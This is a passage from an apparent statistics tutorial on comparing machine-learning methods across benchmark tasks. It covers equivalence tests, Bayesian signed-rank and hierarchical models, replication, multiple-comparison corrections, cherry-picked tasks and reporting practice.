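An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. Wainer (2016) explains in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* that the test assumes the difference is larger than the threshold, and a low p-value is evidence that it is smaller. In practice, it consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the equivalence region, and the methods count as equivalent only if both are significant.

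With a margin of 0.01 in AUC for the C4.5 data, the region runs from −0.01 to +0.01. The mean gain is 0.0155, with a standard error of 0.00545.

- Lower end: the mean is (0.0155 + 0.01)/0.00545 = 4.7 standard errors above −0.01, which gives p = 0.0002. The data rule out a practically important loss.
- Upper end: to show equivalence, the mean would have to be well below +0.01. It is 1.0 standard error above it, which gives p = 0.83.

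The second test fails, so the two versions of C4.5 are not shown to be equivalent. A 90% confidence interval is a simpler way to reach the same answer. The methods are equivalent at the 5% level if the whole interval lies inside the equivalence region. Here the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.025, so it is not entirely inside. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% in one tail.

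The data also don't show that the gain exceeds 0.01 (one-sided p = 0.17). Tuning m very probably helps on average, but 14 tasks are too few to tell whether it helps enough to matter. If only gains above 0.03 mattered, the same interval would establish equivalence.

Showing equivalence can take more tasks than showing a difference. If the true mean gain were zero and the differences varied as much as these do, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 would need about 37 tasks for 80% power. Halving the margin would raise that to about 145 tasks. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) applies the same kind of test to experiments whose results vary from run to run.

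### The Bayesian signed-rank test

In one experiment, *Time for a change* compares five classifiers in pairs on each of the 54 data sets, for a total of 540 comparisons. A t-test found no significant difference in 341 of them. The Bayesian version of the test, which treated differences within ±1 point as equivalent, put more than 95% probability on equivalence in only 74 of the 341, and 40 of those were between J48 and its grafted variant. The other 267 were undecided. Of the 199 significant differences, the Bayesian version classed 142 as practically important and 6 as equivalent, and left 51 undecided.

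For a comparison across data sets, the tutorial offers a Bayesian counterpart of the Wilcoxon test. It works as follows:

1. List the paired differences and add one invented difference, normally zero, to represent the prior.
2. Give every difference a random weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which treats all the real tasks alike and gives the invented one half as much weight on average. Each set of weights describes one possible population of tasks.
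3. Average the differences for every pair of tasks, including each task with itself. Multiply the two tasks' weights, and add the product to one of three totals, depending on whether the average falls below, inside or above the region.
4. Note which of the three totals is largest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The shares of repeats in which each total was the largest are the three reported probabilities.

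The random weights work much like resampling in a bootstrap, where a task drawn twice has double weight. The averages in step 3 are the Walsh averages that underlie the Wilcoxon test, but this method doesn't require the differences to be symmetric.

In the C4.5 data, with a region of ±0.01, rheum and breast cancer average +0.0195, above the region, while adult and voting average +0.007, inside it. With equal weights and no invented difference, 59% of the pairs are above the region, 41% are inside it and none are below. With random weights, the pairs above the region have the largest total weight in roughly 70% of draws, and the pairs inside it in roughly 30%. Like the equivalence test, this result leaves the practical importance of tuning m undecided.

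The tutorial's main example compares naive Bayes, which treats the features of an example as independent within each class, with AODE, which relaxes that assumption and averages several models. Each accuracy comes from ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation. AODE wins on 44 of the 54 data sets, ties on 2 and loses on 8, and the Wilcoxon p-value is about one in a million. The Bayesian test gives AODE a probability of nearly 1 if no region of equivalence is set. When differences within ±1 point count as equivalent, the probabilities are 89.7% for AODE, 10.3% for equivalence and 0.0% for naive Bayes.

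The 89.7% measures confidence that "AODE practically better" is the most common outcome when differences are averaged in pairs. It is not the chance that AODE will be at least a point better on the next data set. In the published differences, AODE leads by more than a point on 24 of the 54 data sets, naive Bayes does so on 3, and the other 27 lie within a point. AODE's median gain is 0.7 points, inside the region of practical equivalence, and its mean gain is 1.9 points, outside it. AODE comes out ahead in the test because its large gains raise the averages of many pairs.

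### The hierarchical model

The signed-rank test takes each task's measured difference as exact, although some tasks are noisier than others. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, model the noise as well. Their model has two levels:

- Within data set i, the differences on the cross-validation folds vary around a true difference δᵢ. They have their own standard deviation, and they are correlated because the training sets overlap.
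- Across data sets, the true differences δᵢ follow a Student distribution around an overall mean δ₀. This distribution can have heavy tails, so a few extreme data sets have less influence on the result.

The analyst sets broad priors for the unknown quantities, and a computer draws thousands of plausible combinations of them from the posterior. For each combination, the computer calculates whether the difference on a new data set would most probably fall below, inside or above the region. The final probability of each outcome is the share of draws in which it was the most probable.

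The model also improves the estimates for individual data sets by pulling each one towards the overall average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In a simplified version of the model, the estimate is

estimated δᵢ = w × (measured difference) + (1 − w) × (average difference)

w = (variance between data sets) / (variance between data sets + noise variance)

Suppose the true differences have a standard deviation of 2 points across data sets, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 point. Then w is 0.8, and if the average gain is 1 point, a measured gain of 6 points shrinks to an estimate of 5. In a simulation with 50 data sets, shrinkage reduced the typical error of these estimates from about 1.9 points to 1.1.

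Corani and colleagues also simulated pairs of classifiers with a typical true difference of 0.5 points, inside their ±1 point region of practical equivalence. With 50 data sets, the Wilcoxon test was significant in about 25% of simulations. The hierarchical model never found a practical difference, and it found equivalence in about 40%. However, it also detected fewer differences just outside the region than the Wilcoxon test did, though the two had similar power once the true difference exceeded 2 points.

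For J48 and its grafted variant, the model gives a probability of 1.00 for equivalence, even with a region half as wide. Corani and colleagues say that significance tests cannot recognise equivalent classifiers, and that running the Wilcoxon test twice, once at each end of the region, would not help. They are right that two non-significant results prove nothing, but an equivalence test requires two significant results, which do support equivalence. The simulations do not compare their model with an equivalence test, which would have been the fair comparison.

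For naive Bayes against AODE, the table in *Time for a change* gives the hierarchical model's probabilities as 72% that AODE is better and 28% that the two are equivalent, although the text says that AODE is better in almost 100% of cases. The two Bayesian methods differ more on AODE against J48. The signed-rank version gives a 91% probability that AODE is better, while the hierarchical model gives 46%, with 51% for equivalence. The tutorial prefers the hierarchical model because it uses more information. However, that model takes about three minutes to run, against less than a second for the signed-rank version, and it needs the result of every fold, which few papers publish.

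### ROCKET and InceptionTime

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared two time-series classifiers, ROCKET and InceptionTime, on 108 data sets. ROCKET's mean accuracy was 0.0041 higher, with 58 wins, 7 ties and 43 losses. The difference is not significant under the Wilcoxon test (p = 0.155). On the same results, the Bayesian signed-rank test gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is meaningfully more accurate and a 17.3% probability that there is no meaningful difference, which leaves 5.0% for InceptionTime.

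The p-value shows only that differences like these would not be unusual if neither method had an advantage, not that the methods are equal. Even if ROCKET's true win rate on untied data sets is 57%, as observed, a sign test would need about 350 untied data sets for 80% power, more than three times the number available.

The Bayesian result rests on nearly the same evidence as the two-sided p-value of 0.155, though it looks much more favourable to ROCKET. Halving 0.155 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08, which in the simplest Bayesian t-test corresponds exactly to a 92% probability that the better-scoring method really is better. If we exclude the 17.3% for equivalence, ROCKET has 94% of the remaining probability, which is close to that figure. Unlike a p-value, the Bayesian result shows which conclusion is most probable.

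Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues describe the 77.7% as the probability that ROCKET would beat InceptionTime. It represents fairly weak confidence that ROCKET tends to do better by more than the margin. As with AODE, it can't be the chance of winning on a new data set, since ROCKET won on only 54% of the 108 data sets. The paper doesn't state the margin beside the result, so readers can't tell whether the 17.3% refers to differences below 1 point or below 0.1 points.

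The methods could also have practically equal means despite the 17.3%. With a margin of 1 point, an equivalence test would succeed if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 3.7 points. Both results could then be correct, because large gains and losses on individual data sets can nearly cancel in the mean even when few pairs have an average close to zero.

How to act on 77.7% depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. *Time for a change* shows that requiring 95% makes sense if a wrong conclusion is 20 times as bad as drawing none. By that standard, the comparison is undecided. If the two classifiers are equal in cost and speed, a user who has to pick one now has a mild reason to pick ROCKET.

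### Objections to the prior and the margin

The prior hardly affects the result for AODE against naive Bayes, although its influence is a common objection to Bayesian analysis. AODE's probability stays between 88.8% and 90.4% whether the invented difference is zero or an enormous gain for either classifier, because 54 real differences outweigh it.

With few tasks, the prior matters much more. If B wins all four tasks in a small benchmark, each time by more than twice the margin, the Bayesian signed-rank test with the usual prior gives B a probability of 99.8%. That drops to 89% if the invented difference used as the prior is an enormous loss instead of zero. An exact sign test gives p = 0.125 for the same four wins. The Bayesian probability is so high because the test, like the bootstrap, gives very little weight to losses that are missing from the sample. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit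 Risk Prediction* adds the Bayesian test partly because significance tests lose power with few data sets. The Bayesian test is more informative, but it can't make up for having only seven data sets.

The hierarchical model's results can also be sensitive to the prior for how heavy the tails of the Student distribution are. When Corani and colleagues replaced their prior with a simpler one from earlier work, the probability that the hidden naive Bayes classifier beats J48 rose from 87% to 95%. Under a strict 95% threshold, changing the prior could therefore change the conclusion.

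The margin is hard to choose in both approaches, because no formula can determine how much accuracy matters to a user. Corani and colleagues defend a margin of 1 point because smaller advantages in experiments may disappear in practice, for instance when the data change over time. They accept that other researchers could legitimately choose differently. Wainer treats changes in error rate below 0.0112 as irrelevant. Wainer tested 14 classifiers on 115 data sets, and the best three were random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine. The first analysis found no significant difference between these three, but that could have been due to a lack of power. Wainer therefore needed a second, Bayesian analysis to conclude that the differences were very probably too small to matter.

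Other margins are harder to defend. *Robustness and Invariance of Hybrid Metaheuristics under Objective Function Transformations* (2025) compares optimisation algorithms on 29 mathematical functions and ignores differences below 10 units. That is reasonable only if a difference of 10 units means about the same on every function. *SELU* (2025), a benchmark of software-engineering texts, sets the margin to 0.1 times the observed effect size between two models, so the margin shrinks as the models get closer and is zero when their averages are equal.

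Two models can also each be practically equivalent to a third without being equivalent to each other. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) treats two models as equivalent if each would beat the other between 35% and 65% of the time. In its statistical model, if A beats B 62% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time, both pairs are equivalent, but A beats C about 73% of the time, which is outside the range. Several replacements with "equivalent" models can therefore add up to a real loss in performance.

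The best protection against choosing a margin to suit the results is to fix it before seeing the scores, as with the tie margin in win/tie/loss counts. Researchers who are unsure of the right margin can report results for several. Reporting the 90% interval from the equivalence test is especially convenient, because readers can compare it with any margin.

### Will a significant result repeat?

A significant difference may not appear again if the same study is repeated. Berrar (2024), in *Estimating the Replication Probability of Significant Classification Benchmark Experiments*, gives the example of a classifier that wins on 29 of 44 data sets (sign test, p = 0.0488). If its true win rate is exactly 29/44, a second study of 44 new data sets has a 57% chance of finding at least 29 wins. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to about a 75% chance of repeating.

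These figures are power calculations that treat the observed effect as the true one. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* does not report power of this kind because it adds no information beyond the p-value. That is correct, but converting a p-value to power is still useful for readers who think p = 0.01 means a 99% chance that the result will repeat, as 60% of the academic psychologists in a 1986 survey did.

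Estimates of the chance of repeating a significant lead are also very uncertain. For 29 wins in 44, the 95% interval for the true win rate is 50.1% to 79.5%, so the chance of another significant lead could be anywhere from 2.5% to 99%. Non-significant results are no more stable. A classifier that wins 24 of 44 data sets (p = 0.65) has an estimated 9% chance of a significant lead next time, but the chance could be as high as 76%.

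Berrar tested the formulas by simulation. One study compared naive Bayes with a support vector machine on 20 artificial data sets, with 1,000 repeats at each of 21 settings. At one setting, naive Bayes won on about 15 of the 20 data sets on average, which gives p = 0.041. There, the sign test repeated its significant result in 54% of cases and the Wilcoxon test in 78%. Bouckaert, in *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments*, had earlier advised against sign tests for the same reason, after measuring how often results changed when the data were randomised differently.

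Across four such studies, results repeated about 95% of the time when the p-value was around 0.003, so Berrar recommends aiming for about 0.003 instead of 0.05. Even this may be too lenient for claims about new tasks, because a result is less likely to repeat when the tasks change. In the two studies that compared classifiers across data sets, each repeat drew fresh examples from the same 20 or 44 artificial sources, so the kinds of task never changed. Berrar's formula for the sign test assumes new data sets. It gives 32 wins in 44 (p = 0.0037) about an 88% chance of repeating, and reaching 95% takes 34 wins (p = 0.0004).

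The t-test on the 14 C4.5 tasks gave p = 0.014. Berrar's method for t-tests converts this into about a 75% chance that 14 new tasks of the same kind would again show a significant gain from tuning m, with an interval from about 13% to almost 100%.

A significant result can fail to replicate even if its direction is right. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) collected results from medicine, economics, psychology and other fields. After adjusting for publication bias, it found that significance alone doesn't make a successful replication likely, but does make it likely that the observed effect has the right direction. This evidence applies only indirectly to machine learning benchmarks.

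Rankings of many models can also be stable overall but unstable in individual places. *FlavourBench* recomputed its ranking on 5,000 random subsets, each with about half of its 534 tasks. The overall order hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of 0.952, but the leading model kept first place in only 46.1% of the subsets.

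## Allowing for many comparisons and for selected tasks

A published comparison of B with A is often one of many that the researchers could have reported. Suppose a team reports a single p-value after trying five variants of B, scoring each by both accuracy and AUC, and comparing them with A on all the tasks and on only the large ones. The team made 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 comparisons, and a second baseline would double that number.

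If none of the differences is real, each test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For m independent tests,

P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95ᵐ

If A and B perform equally well, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, for ten independent tests and 64% for 20. A team that wants to show a gain for B will ignore results that favour A, which lowers the figure for ten tests to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, compared with 2.5% for a single test.

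Tests on the same tasks are rarely independent, because when one variant of B benefits from luck, the others tend to benefit too. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions and tested all six pairs. At least one difference was significant in 19% of the simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests. In the real comparison of six language models on MMLU-Pro, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards.

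### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by using a significance threshold of 0.05/m for each test, where m is the number of tests. This works whether or not the tests are related, because the probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate probabilities, which is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05.

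Holm's 1979 procedure gives the same guarantee but detects more real differences. The analyst sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Suppose B's comparisons with four older methods give the p-values in the first column.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Adjusted p, Bonferroni | Adjusted p, Holm |
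|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Three results are significant without correction, two under Holm and one under Bonferroni. Comparing the adjusted p-values with 0.05 leads to the same conclusions. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by 4, up to a maximum of 1. Holm multiplies the smallest by 4, the next by 3 and so on. If an adjusted value would be lower than the one before it, Holm raises it to equal that value.

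Holm's procedure can use looser thresholds because only true null hypotheses can be wrongly rejected. Suppose k of them are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%.

The C4.5 comparison was part of a larger one. Demšar tested four versions of the program: untuned (A), with m tuned (B), with a second setting tuned, and with both tuned. Demšar ranked the versions on each of the 14 tasks and averaged the ranks. B's average rank was 1.143 places better than A's, a difference of 2.34 standard errors (p = 0.019). Testing whether any tuning improves on A takes three comparisons. B narrowly misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.017 but passes Holm's, which is 0.025 for the second-smallest p-value. Testing whether any two versions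 differ takes six comparisons, and B's lead over A is then too small for the usual test, the Nemenyi test, which requires a gap of 1.25 places. Demšar therefore advises against testing all pairs when the question is whether a new method beats the existing ones.

*An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful corrections for studies that need to compare every pair of methods, such as reviews that don't propose a new one. These corrections use the logical connections between the hypotheses. With five classifiers there are ten pairs. Once one pair is known to differ, at most six of the other nine can still be equal, which happens when four of the classifiers perform identically. Shaffer's procedure can therefore use a threshold of 0.05/6 at that step, where Holm's uses 0.05/9.

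The choice of correction can matter as much as the decision to correct. In García and Herrera's example with 30 data sets, eight of the ten p-values are below 0.05 before correction. Four differences remain significant under the Nemenyi test, five under Holm's procedure, six under Shaffer's, and all eight under the more elaborate Bergmann–Hommel procedure.

### How other methods can change the verdict on A and B

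A more serious problem with tests based on average ranks is that the result for two algorithms can depend on which others are included. The earlier example from Benavoli and colleagues, in which A and B each lead by 30 points on ten of 20 data sets, gives p = 1 when A and B are the only algorithms. The example then adds three more algorithms. On the ten data sets where B wins, all three score between A and B, so B is four ranks ahead. On the ten where A wins, none of them scores in between, so A is only one rank ahead. B's average lead is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 ranks. The critical value for five algorithms is 1.4, so B counts as significantly better than A, although the scores of A and B have not changed.

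This can happen by accident when researchers include weaker variants of their own new algorithm. Suppose they include three. When the new algorithm beats an older rival, the variants may beat that rival too, putting the new algorithm four ranks ahead. When the new algorithm loses, the rival is only one rank ahead. Under this pattern, ten wins in 20 would be enough for a significant result.

Adding algorithms to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets and B clearly better than A, the sign test had 94% power. When three much stronger algorithms were added, the average-rank test had less than 5% power to detect that difference. Its formula assumes that all orderings of the five algorithms are equally likely, so it allows for far more variation than A and B show.

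The problem also appears in real results. Benavoli and colleagues compared naive Bayes with a more flexible version, hidden naive Bayes, on 54 data sets, each time including two of five other classifiers in the analysis. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices of those two. The Wilcoxon test gives p = 0.0002 in every case because it uses only the scores of the two classifiers being compared. They therefore recommend testing each pair of classifiers with the Wilcoxon or sign test and then correcting for the number of pairs.

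But the correction itself still depends on the other methods. In the example of four p-values, 0.015 is significant under Holm. If two more rivals with p-values of 0.5 join the table, the threshold for 0.015 drops from 0.0167 to 0.01, and the result is no longer significant. (Adding a rival with a very small p-value would not have affected it, because Holm's procedure deals with that one first.)

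Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues measured how often this happens with 23 time-series classifiers on 108 data sets. They fixed a core of four classifiers, added four of the other 19, and ran Wilcoxon tests on all pairs with Holm's correction. The core classifiers' scores never changed, but the 3,876 possible sets of four added classifiers produced four patterns of significance within the core. The most common pattern appeared in 48% of cases and the rarest in 3%.

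They also showed that replacing one classifier can reverse the order of two others by average rank. When STSF replaced ResNet in their table, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime, and the difference between them became significant under Holm's correction. STSF is a weaker relative of DrCIF, as ResNet is of InceptionTime, and including a weaker relative tends to improve the stronger method's relative standing.

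### Correct for the whole study, or judge each pair alone?

Demšar, like García and Herrera, wants to control the error rate of the whole study. If seven algorithms are equally good, testing all 21 pairs will produce about one false positive on average. Demšar says that listing the significant pairs then "makes little sense". The argument is stronger for larger tables. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues drew their examples from 24 classifiers, which form 276 pairs. If all 24 were equally good, uncorrected tests would give about 14 false positives.

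Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues want to judge each pair of methods separately and treat the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of scores differ on one benchmark. They object that, with a correction for multiple comparisons, two studies with identical evidence about A and B can lead to opposite conclusions only because one included more methods. Corrections also make real differences easier to miss. A developer who wants to claim that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best existing one can keep adding methods to the comparison until the difference stops being significant. A complete correction would also have to count every variant that the developers tried and discarded, which Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues consider infeasible.

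The last objection shows that published corrections are often too small, which is a poor reason to drop them. Calling the p-value descriptive doesn't solve the selection problem either. The table format that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose bolds results with p below 0.05 by default, and a reader who scans a large table for bold entries will still pick out false positives. But their first objection is hard to answer for someone choosing only between A and B, because that choice doesn't depend on whether the table included a third method.

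Whether a p-value needs correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. If researchers decided in advance to compare A with B, the p-value for that pair needs no correction, however many other methods are in the table. If they searched the table for differences, or want to claim that B beats at least one of several rivals, they should correct for every comparison they could have reported.

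A claim that B beats all of its rivals needs no correction if every comparison is significant at the 5% level. If the claim is false, there is at least one rival that B doesn't beat, and the test against that rival has at most a 5% chance of wrongly showing that B does. The example with four p-values doesn't support this claim, because the fourth p-value is 0.30.

### Choosing the tasks

Selecting tasks can bias a comparison more than selecting tests, and correcting for the number of methods does not account for this. If A and B each win ten of 20 tasks, someone who reports only B's ten wins gets p = 0.002 from a sign test. Similarly, someone who preferred the untuned version of C4.5 could report only four of the 14 tasks (breast cancer, iris, lung cancer and mushroom), on which that version has two wins, two ties and no losses.

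*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) tests a deliberately silly "improvement" that deletes the first quarter of every time series before measuring how similar two series are. It beats the ordinary method on all 20 data sets that the paper selects, which would give p = 0.000002 in a sign test, but results on the whole archive show that it is a bad idea. The paper adds that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

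Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 forecasting methods on subsets of 13 data sets, using subsets of each size, to measure how much the choice of data sets can affect which methods look best. With four data sets, a typical number in published studies, six of the 13 methods (46%) could each be ranked first by selecting the right data sets, and ten (77%) could each be ranked in the top three. With three data sets, the figures were 54% and 92%. The neural network TCN ranked anywhere from first to last on individual data sets, but could look like the best method on a chosen set of six.

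These figures describe what a determined researcher could do with the 715 possible sets of four from 13 data sets, not how often anyone does it. Roque and colleagues also estimate that using six data sets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that the problem also affects comparisons of two methods. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, did better on average than logistic regression over 66 data sets, but reporting only selected data sets could support the opposite conclusion.

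The choice of tasks can affect the results even if no researcher picks them to suit a method. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, argue that a method's success depends partly on which tasks its field has adopted. They averaged the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a language understanding test with eight tasks, separately for every possible set of four tasks. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three.

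Another of their examples is GLUE, an earlier collection in which seven of the eight tasks are about the relationship between two or more pieces of text. This favours models that can process the texts together. Testing B on all of GLUE avoids cherry-picking, but the result may not generalize to other kinds of language task.

Researchers who can't run every task could choose a subset at random, which prevents deliberate selection but leaves the result to chance. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings from random subsets agreed fairly well with the full rankings on average. In the worst case, the rank correlation was −0.19, which means the subset tended slightly to reverse the order of the agents. Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty raised the worst case to 0.56, but this requires earlier results to judge difficulty.

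Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, choose data sets by their measurable features, without using any model's scores. One of their strategies starts with an unusual data set and repeatedly adds the one least like those already chosen. For time-series classification, the model ranking from five data sets chosen by the most successful strategy had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from all 112. That figure is probably somewhat optimistic for a new benchmark, because it comes from the best of several strategies. For recommender systems, the strategies did little better than random choice.

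### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

A developer can also keep the same tasks and train the model on some of them. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else.

Under the mean, the best strategy is to target the tasks with the most room for improvement. If B trails the leader by an average of 2 points over ten tasks, it needs 20 more points in total, and a single task on which it scores 80 or less has enough room for that gain. Under the median, success depends on the number of tasks on which the model reaches the best median among its rivals, regardless of the size of its gains.

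| Tasks to target, median over all models | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against each rival | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The median protects against selective choice of tasks better than the mean on MMLU, but slightly worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Mean win rate is the hardest to rig on both, because the model must overtake many other models on many tasks. With only two methods, the one that wins more tasks has the higher win rate, so that advantage may not carry over.

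The figures in the table are for a typical model; a model already near the top needs to target fewer tasks. On MMLU, 14% of the 22 models could reach first place by targeting five subjects or fewer when ranked by the mean, compared with 5% when ranked by the win rate. Real training on leaked test data might raise scores by less than the calculation assumes, and could lower scores on other tasks.

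### Why a development benchmark gives misleading p-values

Developers usually run many versions of a method on a benchmark and keep the one that scores best. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues point out that p-values are calculated on the assumption that the researchers chose both methods without having seen results on these tasks. Suppose a team tries 20 variants that are really no better than A, and their average differences from A are independent. On average, the best of the 20 will be about 1.9 standard errors ahead of A. With the standard error of 0.0054 from the C4.5 comparison, that is an apparent AUC gain of 0.010 from luck alone. The best variant has a 40% chance of being significantly better than A in an ordinary two-sided test, although its expected gain on new tasks is zero.

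The team could in principle correct for 20 variants. But developers often change a method in response to the last result, so nobody can say how many versions they would have tried if the scores had been different. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers also benefit from thousands of earlier evaluations on the same test, because they copy settings, code and trained weights from methods that have already done well on it.

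In the theoretical worst case, someone who has seen the errors of i earlier models on a test of N items can inflate a new model's accuracy by an amount proportional to √(i/N), and once i is much larger than N, the score no longer indicates quality. Reusing a test set appears to be far less harmful in practice. Studies that built new test sets for popular benchmarks found less overfitting than the theory allows, and an analysis of classification competitions on the website Kaggle found no significant overfitting.

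This is reassuring about new items from the same task, because popular test sets have thousands of items, but much less so about new tasks. A benchmark of 14 tasks has only 14 differences to fit, and a team can easily try more than 14 variants in a week. For a benchmark used this way, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues are right that the p-value describes only the results at hand.

### Held-out tasks and pre-registration

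Testing on held-out tasks restores the usual meaning of the p-value. The team sets some tasks aside before development begins, fixes the final version of B, and then runs A and B on those tasks once. The number of variants the team tried doesn't matter, because none of its choices depended on the held-out scores. If the gain disappears and the team revises B and tests it on the same tasks again, those tasks have become development tasks too.

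Holding out tasks leaves fewer for the final test. If the team in the C4.5 example had held out half of its 14 tasks, B would have had to win all seven for a significant sign test. Held-out tasks also need to resemble the tasks that the claim covers. If all the tasks come from one public collection, holding some out shows whether the gain extends to the rest of that collection, but not whether it extends beyond it.

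Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before seeing the results. For a comparison of two methods, the plan would name the tasks, the baseline, the metric, the main test and the rules for ties and failed runs. Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing among metrics, subsets and tests afterwards. It also lets readers check whether the researchers chose the tasks before seeing the results, which *The UCR Time Series Archive* says readers normally can't do. Researchers can still explore other comparisons, as long as they label them as unplanned.

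If the team developed B on the same public tasks that it names in the plan, the selection happened before the plan was written, and the p-value will still be too small. Using held-out tasks solves that problem, but the team could still try four tests on the held-out scores and report the best. Strong evidence that B will do better on new tasks therefore requires both a plan written in advance and tasks that played no part in developing B.

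## Writing up a comparison and checking a published one

Readers who have both methods' scores on every task can recalculate everything else in a comparison, but they can check very little from two averages. Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests to reanalyse the published table of nine language models because it gives only overall accuracies, not results for each question. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8 to 1.3 points on 14,042 questions, were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A paired test might have found a difference between some of those models.

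### The minimum report

A write-up of a comparison between two methods should contain at least:

- both scores on every task
- the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the rule that defines a tie
- the mean and the median of the paired differences
- an interval for one of these, with the unit that was resampled
- one test, chosen before anyone saw the scores
- the largest losses, with the names of the tasks

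For the C4.5 comparison, the text beside the table of scores could read:

> We compared C4.5 with m fixed at 0 (A) and with m tuned by internal cross-validation (B) on 14 two-class data sets from the UCI repository. The table lists all scores (AUC). B scored higher on 10 data sets, lower on 2, and tied with A to three decimals on the other 2. The mean gain was 0.0155 and the median gain 0.008. The 95% interval for the mean gain is 0.005 to 0.028 (expanded percentile bootstrap, 10,000 resamples of data sets). The paired t-test, our planned test, gives p = 0.014. The largest losses were 0.008 on breast cancer and 0.005 on iris. Tuning m probably raises the average AUC on data sets like these, but we cannot say whether the average gain exceeds 0.01. We also evaluated two other tuned versions and did not correct this p-value for those comparisons.

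The plan to use a t-test is hypothetical. Demšar used the Wilcoxon test on these data, and a writer who had planned that test would report its p-value instead.

Chandrahas's library can print a one-line report with the difference, a 95% interval, the name of the test, the p-value and n, which covers about half of the list. In the library's own example, n is 1,319, the number of test items. For a comparison across tasks, the analyst has to enter one row per task, so that n is the number of tasks and the resampling is done over tasks.

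*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends some of the same practices: reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure.

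### When the summaries disagree

The constructed example of ten tasks is harder to write up, because B wins eight tasks but has the lower mean. An honest author could publish this paragraph:

> B scored 1 percentage point higher than A on eight of the ten tasks, the same on one and 20 points lower on the last. Its median difference from A was +1 point and its mean difference was −1.2 points. With only ten tasks, the mean is very uncertain (95% interval −7.4 to +1.0, expanded percentile bootstrap over tasks; planned paired t-test, p = 0.58), so we do not claim that either method is better on average. We recommend testing B for large failures before replacing A with it. We repeated the run on the task where B lost 20 points, found no error and kept the result. Without that task, the mean difference would be +0.9 points.

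The last two sentences matter because readers will wonder whether the collapse was a fault in the experiment. If the authors had found a fault, they should have corrected it and run both methods again. Dropping the task just because its result is extreme would introduce selection bias.

### Three displays

A scatter plot has a point for each task, with A's score on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Points above the diagonal are wins for B, and the vertical distance to the diagonal is the paired difference. The plot shows how the gain depends on how high the scores are. In the C4.5 data, the three largest gains come from tasks on which A scored below 0.8, and the mushroom task is in the top right corner.

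Small differences are hard to see on such a plot, because the axes must cover the whole range of scores. If the C4.5 plot is 10 centimetres high, the median gain of 0.008 puts a point about 2 millimetres above the diagonal. Points for tasks with similar scores can also overlap.

Plotting the paired differences as bars, sorted from the largest loss to the largest gain, solves both problems. The plot shows the count, the median and any extreme task at once, and in the ten-task example the bar at −20 would be easy to see. However, the bars don't show how hard each task was, so a shorter bar can represent a larger share of the possible improvement, as wine's does compared with cmc's.

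With many methods, there are too many pairs to draw a chart for each. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues designed the Multi-Comparison Matrix for this case. It has a row and a column for each method, and each cell contains the mean difference, the counts of wins, ties and losses, and the p-value from a Wilcoxon test. Below are two cells from their comparison of time-series classifiers and the cells that the two running examples would produce.

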